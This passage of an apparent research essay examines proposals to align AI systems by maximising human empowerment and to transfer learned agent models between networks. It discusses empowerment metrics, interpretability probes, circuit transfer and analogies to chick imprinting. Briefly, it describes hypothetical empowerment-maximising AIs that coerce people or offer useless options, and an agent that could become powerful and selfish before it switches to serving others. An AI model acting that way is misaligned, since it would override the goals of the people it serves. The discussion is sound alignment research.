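Du and colleagues compared the empowerment method with goal inference on the grid. Four blocks trapped a simulated person, and the assistant could move the blocks. When one of two candidate goals was correct, both methods always succeeded, but the person needed an average of 2.57 steps with goal inference and 4.8 with empowerment. When neither candidate was the true goal, goal inference succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, partly because the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal. So empowerment is slower than correct goal inference, but safer when the assistant may be wrong about what someone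 wants.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximum from the definition. Their *effective empowerment* measures how much a person's actions influence later states, given how the person actually behaves:

effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is a randomly chosen later state, and γ makes later terms count for less. To estimate it, they train a network to produce three lists of numbers. One, φ, describes the current situation and includes the person's action. Another, φ′, leaves that action out. The last, ψ, describes a later state. Training makes φ and φ′ match the state that really followed better than states taken from other moments. The assistant's reward is then

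reward = (φ − φ′) · ψ ≈ log [ P(later state | situation, person's action) / P(later state | situation) ],

apart from a constant. The reward is high when the person's action made the later state more likely.

The new method scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 on three Overcooked kitchen layouts with a simulated human, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for an assistant that acted at random. The variance method did worse than the random assistant on all three. But the new method needs to observe the person's actions, and Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people.

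Leaving out the maximum also changes what the method measures. If someone always takes the left door, their action is completely predictable, so it carries no information and their effective empowerment is zero, even if the right door is open. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the person's average reward. But the proof averages over rewards spread evenly across all possible states, so it guarantees nothing for a person with specific goals.

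Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring goals back in, but without guessing which goal a person has. They consider a wide range of possible goals g and estimate V(g), the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried:

power = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ.

They recommend ζ = 2, which favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in total, is worth log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

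In a small world, a computer can calculate V exactly by working backwards from the end. In larger ones, the AI system has to learn an approximation, using a model of the world and of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham tested the learning version on a small grid, where a locked door separated a simulated human from its goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about which square the human wanted to reach.

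### Plenty of bits and nothing to want

One reader of Cannell's post imagined an AI system that forces a person to sit at a machine, encrypts whatever they type and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Their actions would make an enormous difference, so their empowerment would be very high, but they would have no way to bring about what they wanted.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system that maximised empowerment would give a person useless switches instead of letting them reach their goals. The person has four possible goals and three steps to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but provides a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step, the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight options, so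 the three steps give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals, which gives only 3.70 bits.

There is a guarantee in the other direction. Suppose there are N goals, no two of which can come true together, and the person would achieve them with an average probability of p, which is at least 1/N. Then

empowerment ≥ log₂ N + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(N − 1)].

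With four goals and p = 0.9, the person must have at least 1.37 bits of empowerment. So anyone who can get what they want has some empowerment, but having empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can get what they want.

Even without useless switches, empowerment can rank situations differently from the limit above, which rises with the person's ability to achieve goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome counted as a possible goal, and ranked them by both measures. The rankings had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

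Someone therefore has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. The paper points out that people care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies. An empowerment measure has to treat outcomes as the same when the person doesn't care about the difference, and this brings back part of the pointers problem, which empowerment seemed to avoid.

### A test for an empowerment representation

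No published experiment appears to have located a representation of another agent's empowerment inside a network. The assistants described above estimate empowerment with methods researchers designed for that purpose, so their success doesn't show that a network trained for something else would learn to represent it. The Overcooked agents encoded their partners' speed, but speed is only one of the things that determine what a partner can do.

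An invented game shows how a test could work. Two partners each have two rooms joined by a locked door, and each room is three squares by three. The network must choose one partner to send on an errand before the game picks the destination at random from that partner's 18 squares. If the partner gets there within three moves, the network earns a reward, which differs between partners and from game to game.

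A partner in the centre of a room can reach all nine of the room's squares in three moves, so its empowerment is 3.17 bits. If it can open the door, it can also reach four squares in the next room, which raises its empowerment to 3.70 bits for 13 squares. Each partner picked up a red or a blue key earlier in the game, and each door is red or blue. If all four combinations are equally common, neither colour alone predicts the partner's empowerment. The partner's distance from the door and the walls is always the same, so a probe can't succeed by measuring distance.

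The fees make empowerment differ from the network's expected reward. A partner with a fee of 4 and 9 reachable squares is worth 4 × 9/18 = 2.00 points on average, and one with a fee of 3 and 13 reachable squares is worth 3 × 13/18 = 2.17.

Researchers would train a linear regression to predict each partner's empowerment from the activations and test it on new partners and rooms. It should predict better than the same regression trained on the raw record of the game, on an untrained network's activations, or on expected reward alone. They would also need to choose which kind of empowerment to predict. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes what an agent could do in principle, what it believes it could do, and what it can do given how it chooses its actions. These three quantities would differ for a partner that wrongly thinks its key doesn't fit.

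Patching would then test whether the network uses the information. Suppose partner A has a fee of 4 and 9 reachable squares, and partner B has a fee of 3 and 13 reachable squares, so the network picks B. The researchers replace A's activations along the directions they found with those from another game, in which A has 13 reachable squares but a fee of 1. If those directions carry A's empowerment, A should be worth 4 × 13/18 = 2.89 points and the network should switch to A. If they carry A's expected reward, A should be worth 0.72 points and the network should stay with B. Random edits of the same size would show how often the network switches by chance.

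Even if the network's choice switches, the directions might encode only "A's key fits". The researchers should test the same directions in games where a partner's options depend on something else, such as boxes in its way or the ability to move two squares at once. If the directions still predict and control the network's choice, they represent something close to empowerment. If they work only with keys, the network has probably learned a rule about keys. Varying the network's own options independently would also help show whether it uses one representation for its own empowerment and its partners'.

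This game rewards the network for representing what its partners can reach, so a positive result would show only that a network can learn such a representation when the task rewards it. The result would also cover only the next three moves, not the long run that Cannell's argument is about.

### Objections and Cannell's replies

People often give up options for something they value more. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and then have fewer holidays to choose from. Readers of Cannell's post mentioned a submarine trip and a protester who asks to be tied to a tree. One reader also pointed to Lunar Lander, where Du and colleagues found that too much weight on empowerment made the copilot hover and prevent the player from landing, because a lander has more options in the air than on the ground.

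Cannell agrees that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, which is why the title of his post includes the word "almost". He suggests using learned human values for the short-term part, which he expects to be easier to model. He thinks the lander game is too short. If the craft could run out of fuel and its crew had years of life ahead of them, landing safely would keep the most options open.

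This is a fair point about the game, but a real assistant would still need a horizon. It would hover over people if the horizon were too short and never let them spend their savings if it were too long. Using learned values for the short term means developers still have to extract some values. And a second model for short-term pleasures couldn't handle some long-term choices, such as having a child.

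Another reader objects that people with more power can make worse mistakes. We fence off stairs from young children and restrict the sale of dangerous drugs, although both measures take options away. Cannell replies that these restrictions increase empowerment in the long run, because injury and addiction destroy far more options than the restrictions do. He argues that the AI system should use its own understanding of the stairs, not the child's.

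The standard definition can't give this answer because it takes the maximum over all the ways the child could act, including never falling. Adding a fence can therefore only lower the score or leave it unchanged. To favour the fence, the system has to predict that the child might fall. Cannell himself notes that pure capacity overstates what people can do. For example, anyone could take control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency by typing the right characters, but nobody can work out which characters those are. But he also thinks modelling human irrationality is generally a mistake.

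Heitzig and Potham do model it, and as a result their measure doesn't always favour more options. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they calculate that a robot should offer a person about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the one they want. With β and ζ both equal to 2, this is about six. But the robot now needs to know how people turn wants into actions, which behaviour alone can't settle.

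Empowering one person can also disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to increase one user's effective empowerment on grids that also contained a bystander. They measured the harm as

disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant,

where the reference could be an assistant that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated grids, for example because the assistant's choices left a box in the bystander's way. The assistant didn't need to intend any harm, since the bystander simply wasn't part of its objective.

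Cannell would have the system empower humanity broadly, and perhaps other agents too, depending on how widely it recognises agency. That brings the bystander into the objective but leaves open how to weigh one person against another. Heitzig and Potham propose adding people up as

total = −( Σ 2^(−ξW) )^η,

where W is each person's power in bits, ξ controls how strongly the formula protects the least powerful, and η discourages swings in power over time. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have one bit each, so the total is −(½ + ½)^η = −1. If one of them loses that bit, the sum in brackets is more than 1 however much the other gains, so the total always gets worse. Nobody's last choice between two options can be traded away for another person's benefit. Many people would welcome that rule, but it is a moral judgement that designers have to make, and no probe could find the right value of ξ in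 a network.

McCluskey raises a more general doubt in *Blog post review*. He is willing to believe that empowerment explains more than 95 per cent of human activity, but does not think this is quite enough to ensure that an AI system that maximises his empowerment will help him. The share of people's activity that empowerment explains is also a poor measure of how much it matters to them. Someone may spend most of their life increasing their options, by earning, learning and staying healthy, for the sake of a few things that do not increase them.

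## Cutting out a circuit and moving it to another network

Once researchers have found the part of a network that represents what its partners want, Cannell would have them prune away the rest and use what remains in a successor. They could carry over four different things, and each needs something different from the successor:

| What moves | In the fruit game | What the successor needs |
|---|---|---|
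| Pruned subnetwork | The weights that turn a partner's moves into an estimate of its favourite fruit | Inputs in the form those weights expect, and a use for their output |
| Direction or subspace | The 512 numbers that point from "wants berries" to "wants apples" | Activations in which that direction means the same thing, or a map that translates it |
| Readout | A probe that turns activations into a score for apples | Activations that the probe can read, or a map that translates them |
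| Training labels | A list of games with the old network's estimate of the fruit in each | The same games as inputs, and further training |

A pruned subnetwork contains the computation itself, so in principle it could infer what a new partner wants. A direction or a probe is useful only if the successor has already learned to make that inference. Labels depend least on the successor's internals, because any network can train on them. But the successor would also learn the old network's mistakes, and it might learn a rule that matches the labels only in the games it trained on.

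### Pruning with a learned mask

Researchers can't try every possible way of pruning a network. Llama-3 1B, a small language model, has 528 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which makes 2⁵²⁸ possible subsets. They can instead give each part j a gate m_j between 0 and 1 and let gradient descent set the gates. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, used gates of this form:

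gated activation = m_j × (normal activation) + (1 − m_j) × (corrupted activation)

The corrupted activation comes from a similar input without the relevant information. In the fruit game, this could be the same board with the partner's earlier moves scrambled. Training minimises

loss = (difference between the normal and gated outputs) + λ × (average of all the gates).

The first term rewards keeping the parts the network needs to produce its normal output, and the second rewards closing gates. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the behaviour less well. After training, the researchers keep the parts with the highest scores.

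### Three tests of a circuit

*Faithfulness* measures how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full network's score − corrupted score).

If the full network opens the right gate 95 per cent of the time, the corrupted network 50 per cent and the circuit 86 per cent, faithfulness is (86 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 0.8.

*Completeness* means that the circuit isn't missing anything relevant. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose the network has two sets of neurons that track the partner's fruit, and the second takes over if the first fails. A circuit that contains only the first set could score 1 for faithfulness. But if researchers disable that set in both the circuit and the full network, the circuit performs at chance while the full network performs almost as well as before. A proxy without the second set might fail in the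 unusual situations where the old network relied on it.

*Minimality* means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. To test for it, researchers remove each part in turn and check whether the circuit gets worse. They also need to repeat the test with other parts already missing, since a part with a backup can look unnecessary. Unnecessary parts are a problem in a proxy because they could carry something unwanted, such as the old network's own preference for berries.

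All three results depend on the examples used to find and test the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports seven pairs of task variants where the circuit for each variant failed on the other. When the task was to complete sentences such as "Tom gave the keys to", replacing the names with letters was enough to cause this in all three models tested. Yet of all the connections in either circuit of a pair, 30% to 48% were in both, compared with 58% for circuits found from two halves of the same variant and 3% for random circuits. So a circuit found with one group of partners could fail with another, even if it contains many of the right connections.

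### Why a circuit may not run alone

A circuit with a high faithfulness score may still fail when researchers cut it out of the network. In the test described above, the rest of the network still supplies corrupted activations, which carry the wrong information but resemble the circuit's normal inputs. Deleting the rest of the network removes those inputs. A stricter test would delete everything outside the circuit and then measure the behaviour again.

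The circuit also relies on features computed in earlier layers. A circuit in layer 20 that infers a partner's favourite fruit may need earlier layers to recognise the partner, the fruit and the walls. Developers could keep all those layers, but then they would have pruned very little. They could instead use the successor's own versions of these features, but they would have to find them and convert them into the form the circuit takes as input.

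Many parts of a network also have several functions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues review evidence that networks don't divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers. Single neurons and heads respond to several kinds of feature, and some representations may extend over multiple layers. The heads that Sahin and colleagues found using false-belief stories are one example of parts with several functions. Keeping such a head keeps its other functions, but removing it may break the agent model.

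### Copying weights between close relatives

Copying weights directly is most likely to work when one network is a lightly retrained version of the other, because both probably still store information in much the same places. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried this with two versions of Microsoft's small language model Phi, Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and with Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-trained version. They ran both models in each pair on maths problems and compared the size of the activations that each weight matrix produced. They then took between 8 and 128 of the matrices whose activations differed most in size and copied them from the better model into the worse one, without further training. They could copy a matrix only if the other model had one with the same name and shape.

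With answers limited to 128 tokens, Phi-3.5 solved 16 per cent of the problems and Phi-3 solved 30 per cent. After receiving 64 matrices from Phi-3, Phi-3.5 solved 26 per cent. The paper measures this as

recovery = (score after − score before) / (donor's score − score before),

which gives 71 per cent. The most striking result is a recovery of 300 per cent with answers limited to 32 tokens, where the transplant raised Phi-3 from 6 to 12 per cent although its donor, Phi-3.5, scored only 8.

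But the test had only 50 questions, so the 300 per cent figure means three extra correct answers where the two models had differed by one. The reported scores also use whichever number of matrices worked best at each answer length, which favours lucky results. The experiment shows that a network can keep working after receiving dozens of matrices from a closely related one, but not that those matrices hold a self-contained skill. A successor with a different size or design couldn't receive them.

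### Translating between activation spaces

Two networks trained separately may store the same information in different neurons. In *model stitching*, researchers run the early layers of one network, translate their activations with a simple learned map, and feed the result into the later layers of another. If the combined network still performs well, the two networks represent information in compatible ways. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi compared image networks this way in 2015, and Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak revisited the method in 2021.

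Stitching is one source of evidence that good networks learn similar representations. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a prominent version of this idea in 2024, the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which predicts that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) concludes that the representations in language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. The paper tests this by fitting a rotation to vectors for one set of concepts, then using that rotation to steer another model with concepts left out of the fit.

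The usual map is linear, plus a constant. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and record the activations aᵢ of network A and bᵢ of network B for each input i. They then choose the matrix W and the constant c that minimise

Σ ‖W aᵢ + c − bᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the ordinary least-squares error, and the second discourages large weights. If the columns of A and B hold the two networks' activations with their averages subtracted, the solution is

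W = B Aᵀ (A Aᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Such maps can be large. A full map from 4,096 to 5,120 activations has 4,096 × 5,120 entries, or about 21 million. Each of the 5,120 outputs has its own 4,096 weights, so with only a thousand inputs and λ at zero, infinitely many maps would fit perfectly and most would fail on new inputs. One remedy is a low-rank map, which first compresses the activations to a small number r and then expands them:

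W = U V, where V has r × 4,096 entries and U has 5,120 × r.

With r = 64, the map has about 590,000 entries. But it can carry only 64 independent directions, so it may lose an agent model that contributes little to the activations overall.

Directions and probes need different translations. A direction is a change in activations, so the map from A to B carries it forwards. A probe has to read B's activations, so researchers translate those activations back to A and apply the original probe there:

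direction in B = W_(A→B) d

probe score in B = w · (W_(B→A) b) = (W_(B→A)ᵀ w) · b.

For example, suppose B stores the same two quantities as A but makes the first ten times larger, so that b = (10a₁, a₂). The direction (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B. A probe that computes a₁ + a₂ becomes 0.1b₁ + b₂. Translating the probe as if it were a direction would give 10b₁ + b₂, which equals 100a₁ + a₂ and gives the first quantity 100 times the weight of the second.

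### What has moved successfully

Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues moved steering vectors between language models in 2025, mainly using a nonlinear map. Their results with linear maps were mixed or negative, according to *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), by Bello, Das and colleagues. Bello and colleagues had more success with a linear map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, fitted on millions of tokens of general text. On most of their multiple-choice tasks, the larger model responded similarly to a vector carried over from the smaller model and to a vector of its own. Both models use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces, and the paper's hypothesis covers only models that share a tokenizer and training data.

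Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, also worked within model families, and trained maps in both directions so that each roughly undid the other. They measured how well stitched models predicted text, with a lower loss meaning better predictions:

| Early layers | Later layers | Loss of the stitched model | Loss of each model alone |
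|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.08 | 3.07 and 2.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 3.28 | 2.52 and 2.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 2.73 | 2.52 and 2.36 |

Adding the later layers of the larger GPT-2 model brought almost no improvement over the smaller model alone, and both Gemma combinations did worse than either of their component models alone. A successor could similarly lose much of its advantage in any computation that passes through an older, smaller network.

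Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M and applied them to translated activations from Pythia-160M. Averaged over eight classification tasks, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Vectors that made Gemma answer in a particular language transferred less reliably. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions worked even less well.

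The team also moved features from sparse autoencoders. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning, such as animals, tended to transfer either well or badly. A feature for what another agent wants would be a feature for meaning, so the average success rate across features is a poor guide to whether it would transfer. One structural feature helped to switch off a later attention head in GPT-2 small. It kept this role in GPT-2 medium but also acted to switch attention on, which the researchers could not explain.

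A comparison across model families suggests that probes generally move better than directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B using 12,800 neutral texts. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment, in all six combinations of source and target, which made 12 cases. Each score compares the transferred version with the target model's own:

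probe retained = (transferred probe's score − 0.5) / (own probe's score − 0.5)

steering retained = (effect of transferred direction) / (effect of own direction).

The transferred probes retained 81 to 91 per cent and the transferred directions 44 to 93 per cent. The probe did better in 11 of the 12 cases, but by the researchers' preset criteria, nine cases were inconclusive. Part of the loss may also come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variation in activations on neutral text but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about the two concepts. Anyone moving an agent model should therefore fit the map on data that includes plenty of inputs involving other agents.

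Sadeghi and Becker also found that the best direction for reading a concept was not the best for changing it, even within one model. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, when both edits disturbed unrelated text equally. Researchers who translate a probe into the successor and steer with it could therefore lose much of the effect even if the translation is perfect.

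Networks of different depths also have no obvious matching layers. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained maps between the activations of 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method predicts each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of layers in the other, and the weights can change with the input. For most layers, the mixture came mainly from a band of neighbouring layers in the other model. Restricting each layer to a single counterpart made the maps much worse, as did using the same weights for all inputs.

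Even with these more flexible maps, a transferred probe that predicted whether a model would answer trivia questions wrongly scored only 0.66 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Pairing layers by relative depth gave 0.65 to 0.66. The maps came from about a thousand training conversations, so more data might help. But if the best match between layers varies with the input, developers could not expect an old circuit to work in one fixed layer of the successor.

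### Moving a description of the circuit

Researchers could also transfer information about which parts matter rather than the parts themselves. Shao and colleagues scored how important each part of a smaller model was for a task, then learned a matrix that converts those scores into gates for a larger model. The circuit consists of the larger model's own parts, so researchers don't have to translate any weights.

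For multiple-choice questions, the table compares the best circuits predicted in this way with circuits that the researchers found by analysing the larger model directly. The scores are faithfulness averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| From → to | Predicted circuit | Direct analysis | Random mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
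| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 0.25 |

The apparent complete success in the first row is relative to direct analysis, which also did poorly on the 3B model. Where direct analysis worked well, the predicted circuits recovered at most half of its score. The method did carry over to new tasks. Between the two smaller Llama models, a matrix trained on five tasks predicted circuits for a sixth with an average score of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for direct analysis.

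This might be enough if the proxy only has to help find the successor's own agent model, but it would not help if the successor had none.

### Has anyone moved an agent model?

The transfer experiments above concern languages, sentiment, truthfulness and general skills. The closest to moving an agent model is an experiment by Holmov and colleagues, who rotated one chat model's representations of users to fit another model, with partial success. Each transfer moved an inference about one user. The second model still needed a way to use that inference, and it did not gain the first model's ability to make such inferences.

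Probes that predict preferences can also transfer between personas played by a single model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how much each of seven personas would value various tasks. For every pair of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than assuming that the two had the same preferences. The probes' weights often pointed in very different directions, so comparing the angles between probes can be a poor way to tell whether they read the same information. All the personas ran on one model, so the result shows that they share some of the machinery behind preferences, but not that another network could use that machinery.

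A network can use another network's model of an agent when that model is written out in words. *BASIS* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B other models' written predictions of what people believed and what they were like. This improved its solutions in most cases, with the largest gain, 12.59 points, on problems involving culture. The predictions were part of the input, not training labels, but the result suggests that one network's description of a person can help another even if their activations don't match.

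*ToM2Vec* (2026) trains an agent to predict its partner's next thoughts, in the form of the partner's hidden states. During training, both are copies of the same model, because the predictions and the hidden states have to share one activation space. The trained agent could then work with other partner models, including a stronger one whose internals were not public. So a network may need a shared activation space only while it learns to model others. But *ToM2Vec* trained the agent to model its partner instead of giving it a circuit cut from an earlier network.

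### Transplanting what an agent remembers about its partner

Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a simpler experiment for their Overcooked agents. Normally, an agent starts each episode with an empty memory and has to learn how fast its partner is. Researchers could instead start it with the final hidden state, a list of 128 numbers, from an earlier episode with the same partner. If that state contains a usable partner model, the agent should assign jobs well from the start and deliver more soup early in the episode than an agent with an empty memory.

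The hidden state may also contain information about the kitchen, such as whether a pot is full, so an improvement alone would not show that the partner model had moved. Transplanting a state from an episode with a partner who had the opposite strengths would be a better test. If the partner model moved too, the agent should give its new partner the wrong job at first and do worse than an agent with an empty memory. Researchers could also transplant only the part of the state that encodes the partner's speed, and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

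The same experiment could test transfer between two separately trained agents if researchers fit a map between their hidden states. To fit it, they would give both agents identical observations from recorded episodes. A full map would have only 128 × 128 entries, about 16,000, so it would need far less data than a map between language models. The partners in the final test should not appear in the recordings. If a translated memory of a slow server made the second agent keep its partner away from serving, the second agent would be using what the first had learned.

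That would still move only a memory of one partner. To move the ability to form such memories, researchers could keep the first network running, let it watch each new partner, and feed its translated hidden state to the second network. The second agent would also need to know how to respond to partners of different speeds. An agent trained with a single partner might never have learned this, and could fail the test even if the partner model was transferred correctly.

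## Connecting the proxy to what a successor learns

A proxy copied into a successor would model other agents only as well as the old network did. The successor will probably learn a better model from its own experience, so if its goals depended on the copy, they would depend on the worse model.

Cannell would therefore use the proxy to find the successor's own agent model, then replace the proxy with that model. In his original post, also titled *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he calls this *correlation-guided proxy matching* because the proxy and the model should be active at the same times.

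### Proxy matching as an algorithm

The post gives no formula, but the idea translates into five steps:

1. Freeze the proxy, run it on the same experiences as the successor, and record its output p in each episode t.
2. Record the candidate features f₁, f₂, … inside the successor. These could be single activations or the features of a sparse autoencoder.
3. Score how closely each candidate follows the proxy over a chosen period.
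4. Connect the best match to the part of the successor that evaluates plans.
5. Reduce the proxy's influence until the learned feature does the job alone.

The simplest score is the ordinary correlation coefficient,

rⱼ = Σ (pₜ − p̄)(fⱼₜ − f̄ⱼ) / √[ Σ (pₜ − p̄)² × Σ (fⱼₜ − f̄ⱼ)² ],

where the bars mark averages over the period. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The handover could then be gradual:

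utility = (1 − λ) p + λ f_best, with λ rising from 0 to 1.

A brain could do something similar without calculating correlations. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes a model that also weakens a connection when the receiving cell is active and the sending cell is not. If an innate circuit drives the receiving cell, the features that best match that cell's activity should end up with the strongest connections to it.

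A successor may have millions of candidate features, so some will match the proxy by chance. With a million unrelated features, the strongest chance correlation would be about 0.45 over 100 independent episodes and about 0.05 over 10,000. Developers could also train a probe to predict the proxy's output from a weighted sum of activations. This would find concepts that the successor spreads over many activations, but a flexible probe can also learn the proxy's mistakes.

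The chosen feature also has to respond to futures that the successor only predicts. A feature that responds when the successor observes a satisfied partner, but not when it predicts one, would be useless for planning.

### When to match, and on what data

Cannell expects matching to work best early, while the learned circuit is still simple enough to resemble the crude proxy. Once the two are connected, the successor's goals benefit from everything more the circuit learns. But if developers match too early, the right feature may not exist yet, and they would connect the proxy to something else that resembles it.

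Waiting is also risky. In Cannell's design, an agent starts out pursuing its own empowerment because it needs a motive to learn about the world before it has anyone to care about. It may have a poor model of others if it switches to serving them too soon, but it may already be powerful and selfish if it switches too late. Cannell calls this balance tricky and offers no rule for it.

The data matter as much as the timing. In Overcooked, both players benefit from every soup, so a proxy for the partner's success would track the successor's own reward equally well. Developers would need episodes in which the two players' rewards vary independently. Those episodes would also need to stay close to the conditions in which the proxy is accurate. Cannell cites imprinting as an example of what happens when an animal's early experience differs too much from what evolution prepared it for.

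### Chicks and stuffed hens

In filial imprinting, a newly hatched bird learns to recognise and follow a particular object, usually its mother. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that chicks also imprint on coloured boxes and balls, and that 15 minutes of exposure can be enough.

Chicks seem to have an innate detector as well as this ability to learn. McCabe describes experiments in which researchers destroyed a forebrain region that chicks need for imprinting. Chicks trained on a coloured box or cylinder lost their preference for it, but those trained on a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, lost theirs only partly. So something other than the learned memory was drawing them to the fowl.

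Later experiments traced the attraction to the head and neck, and then to the arrangement of the eyes and beak. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* recounts that chicks prefer a whole stuffed fowl to a box covered in scrambled pieces of one. But the detector is crude enough that chicks with no visual experience also approach a stuffed duck or polecat. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that such chicks prefer moving dots that follow the pattern of a walking animal, even when the animal is a cat.

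Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022), in *The power of innate*, studied how the innate preference interacts with learning. They hatched chicks in the dark and, about a day later, put each one in a running wheel facing either a rotating stuffed fowl or a rotating red box with a light inside. Some chicks had one 40-minute session and others had three. The experiments used 125 chicks in all. The researchers then showed each chick both objects in turn and calculated

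preference = 100 × (wheel turns towards the training object) / (all wheel turns).

Ten minutes after training, the chicks trained on the box preferred their object more strongly than the chicks trained on the fowl preferred theirs. By the next day, the preference for the box had faded, while the preference for the fowl had held steady. Some chicks that had been given three training sessions then spent 40 minutes with the other object. A day after that, those that had started with the fowl still preferred it, with a score of 67 per cent, while those that had started with the box scored 48 per cent, which is no preference. The phase of preferring new things that chicks sometimes go through would not explain why only the preference for the box faded. Cherepov and colleagues think the innate preference was still developing and came to outweigh what the chicks had learned about the box.

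Imprinting itself seems to be partly what ends the period in which chicks imprint most readily, because an imprinted chick avoids unfamiliar objects. A chick can still become attached to a second object after long exposure, but its first preference tends to return later. If a successor behaved similarly, a bad early match would be hard to undo.

The innate preference can be brief. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* compared three breeds. In the first five minutes, the chicks generally preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one. The breeds then diverged, and over the whole test two of them appeared to have no preference.

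All this fits proxy matching fairly well, but it also fits a simpler explanation. The detector may only make the chick approach hens and look at them, and the chick may learn about hens because it sees them so often. The detector would then affect the chick's training data rather than pick out a matching circuit from those the chick has learned. The equivalent for a successor would be showing it many scenes that contain other agents, and developers would still have to find the right feature afterward.

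### Faces in the first hour of life

Cannell's other example is the newborn's face detector. In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (1975), Goren, Sarty and Wu moved patterns in front of 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a simple face than two scrambled versions or a blank.

Researchers disputed this result and largely ignored it until Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) replicated it, including in a second maternity hospital, in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*. They found that both the arrangement of the facial features and some of their details mattered in the first hour of life. Using a different method with babies up to five months old, they found that the tendency to follow faces declined during the second month.

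Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, explained this with two processes. CONSPEC, inborn information about the structure of a face, guides where newborns look. CONLERN learns what people look like, and doesn't influence where babies look until they are about two months old. The timing resembles Cannell's handover from a crude circuit to a learned one. But in later versions of the theory, according to the review *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, the inborn detector stays active throughout life.

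Critics doubt that the inborn preference is for faces at all. Under one rival theory, which Morton, Johnson and Maurer (1990) discuss, newborns respond only to how much contrast a pattern has at each scale and orientation, regardless of how its parts are arranged. Under another, they prefer any top-heavy pattern, meaning one with more in its upper half, perhaps because the eye is more sensitive to that part of the view. This bias would favor faces, which have two eyes above one mouth. *Face Processing in Early Development*, a review, cites an experiment in which newborns preferred top-heavy patterns whether or not they were faces. By three months, babies prefer faces but no longer prefer top-heavy shapes in general, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*. *Face detection mechanisms* recommends testing with upside-down faces and asymmetric patterns to help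 settle the question.

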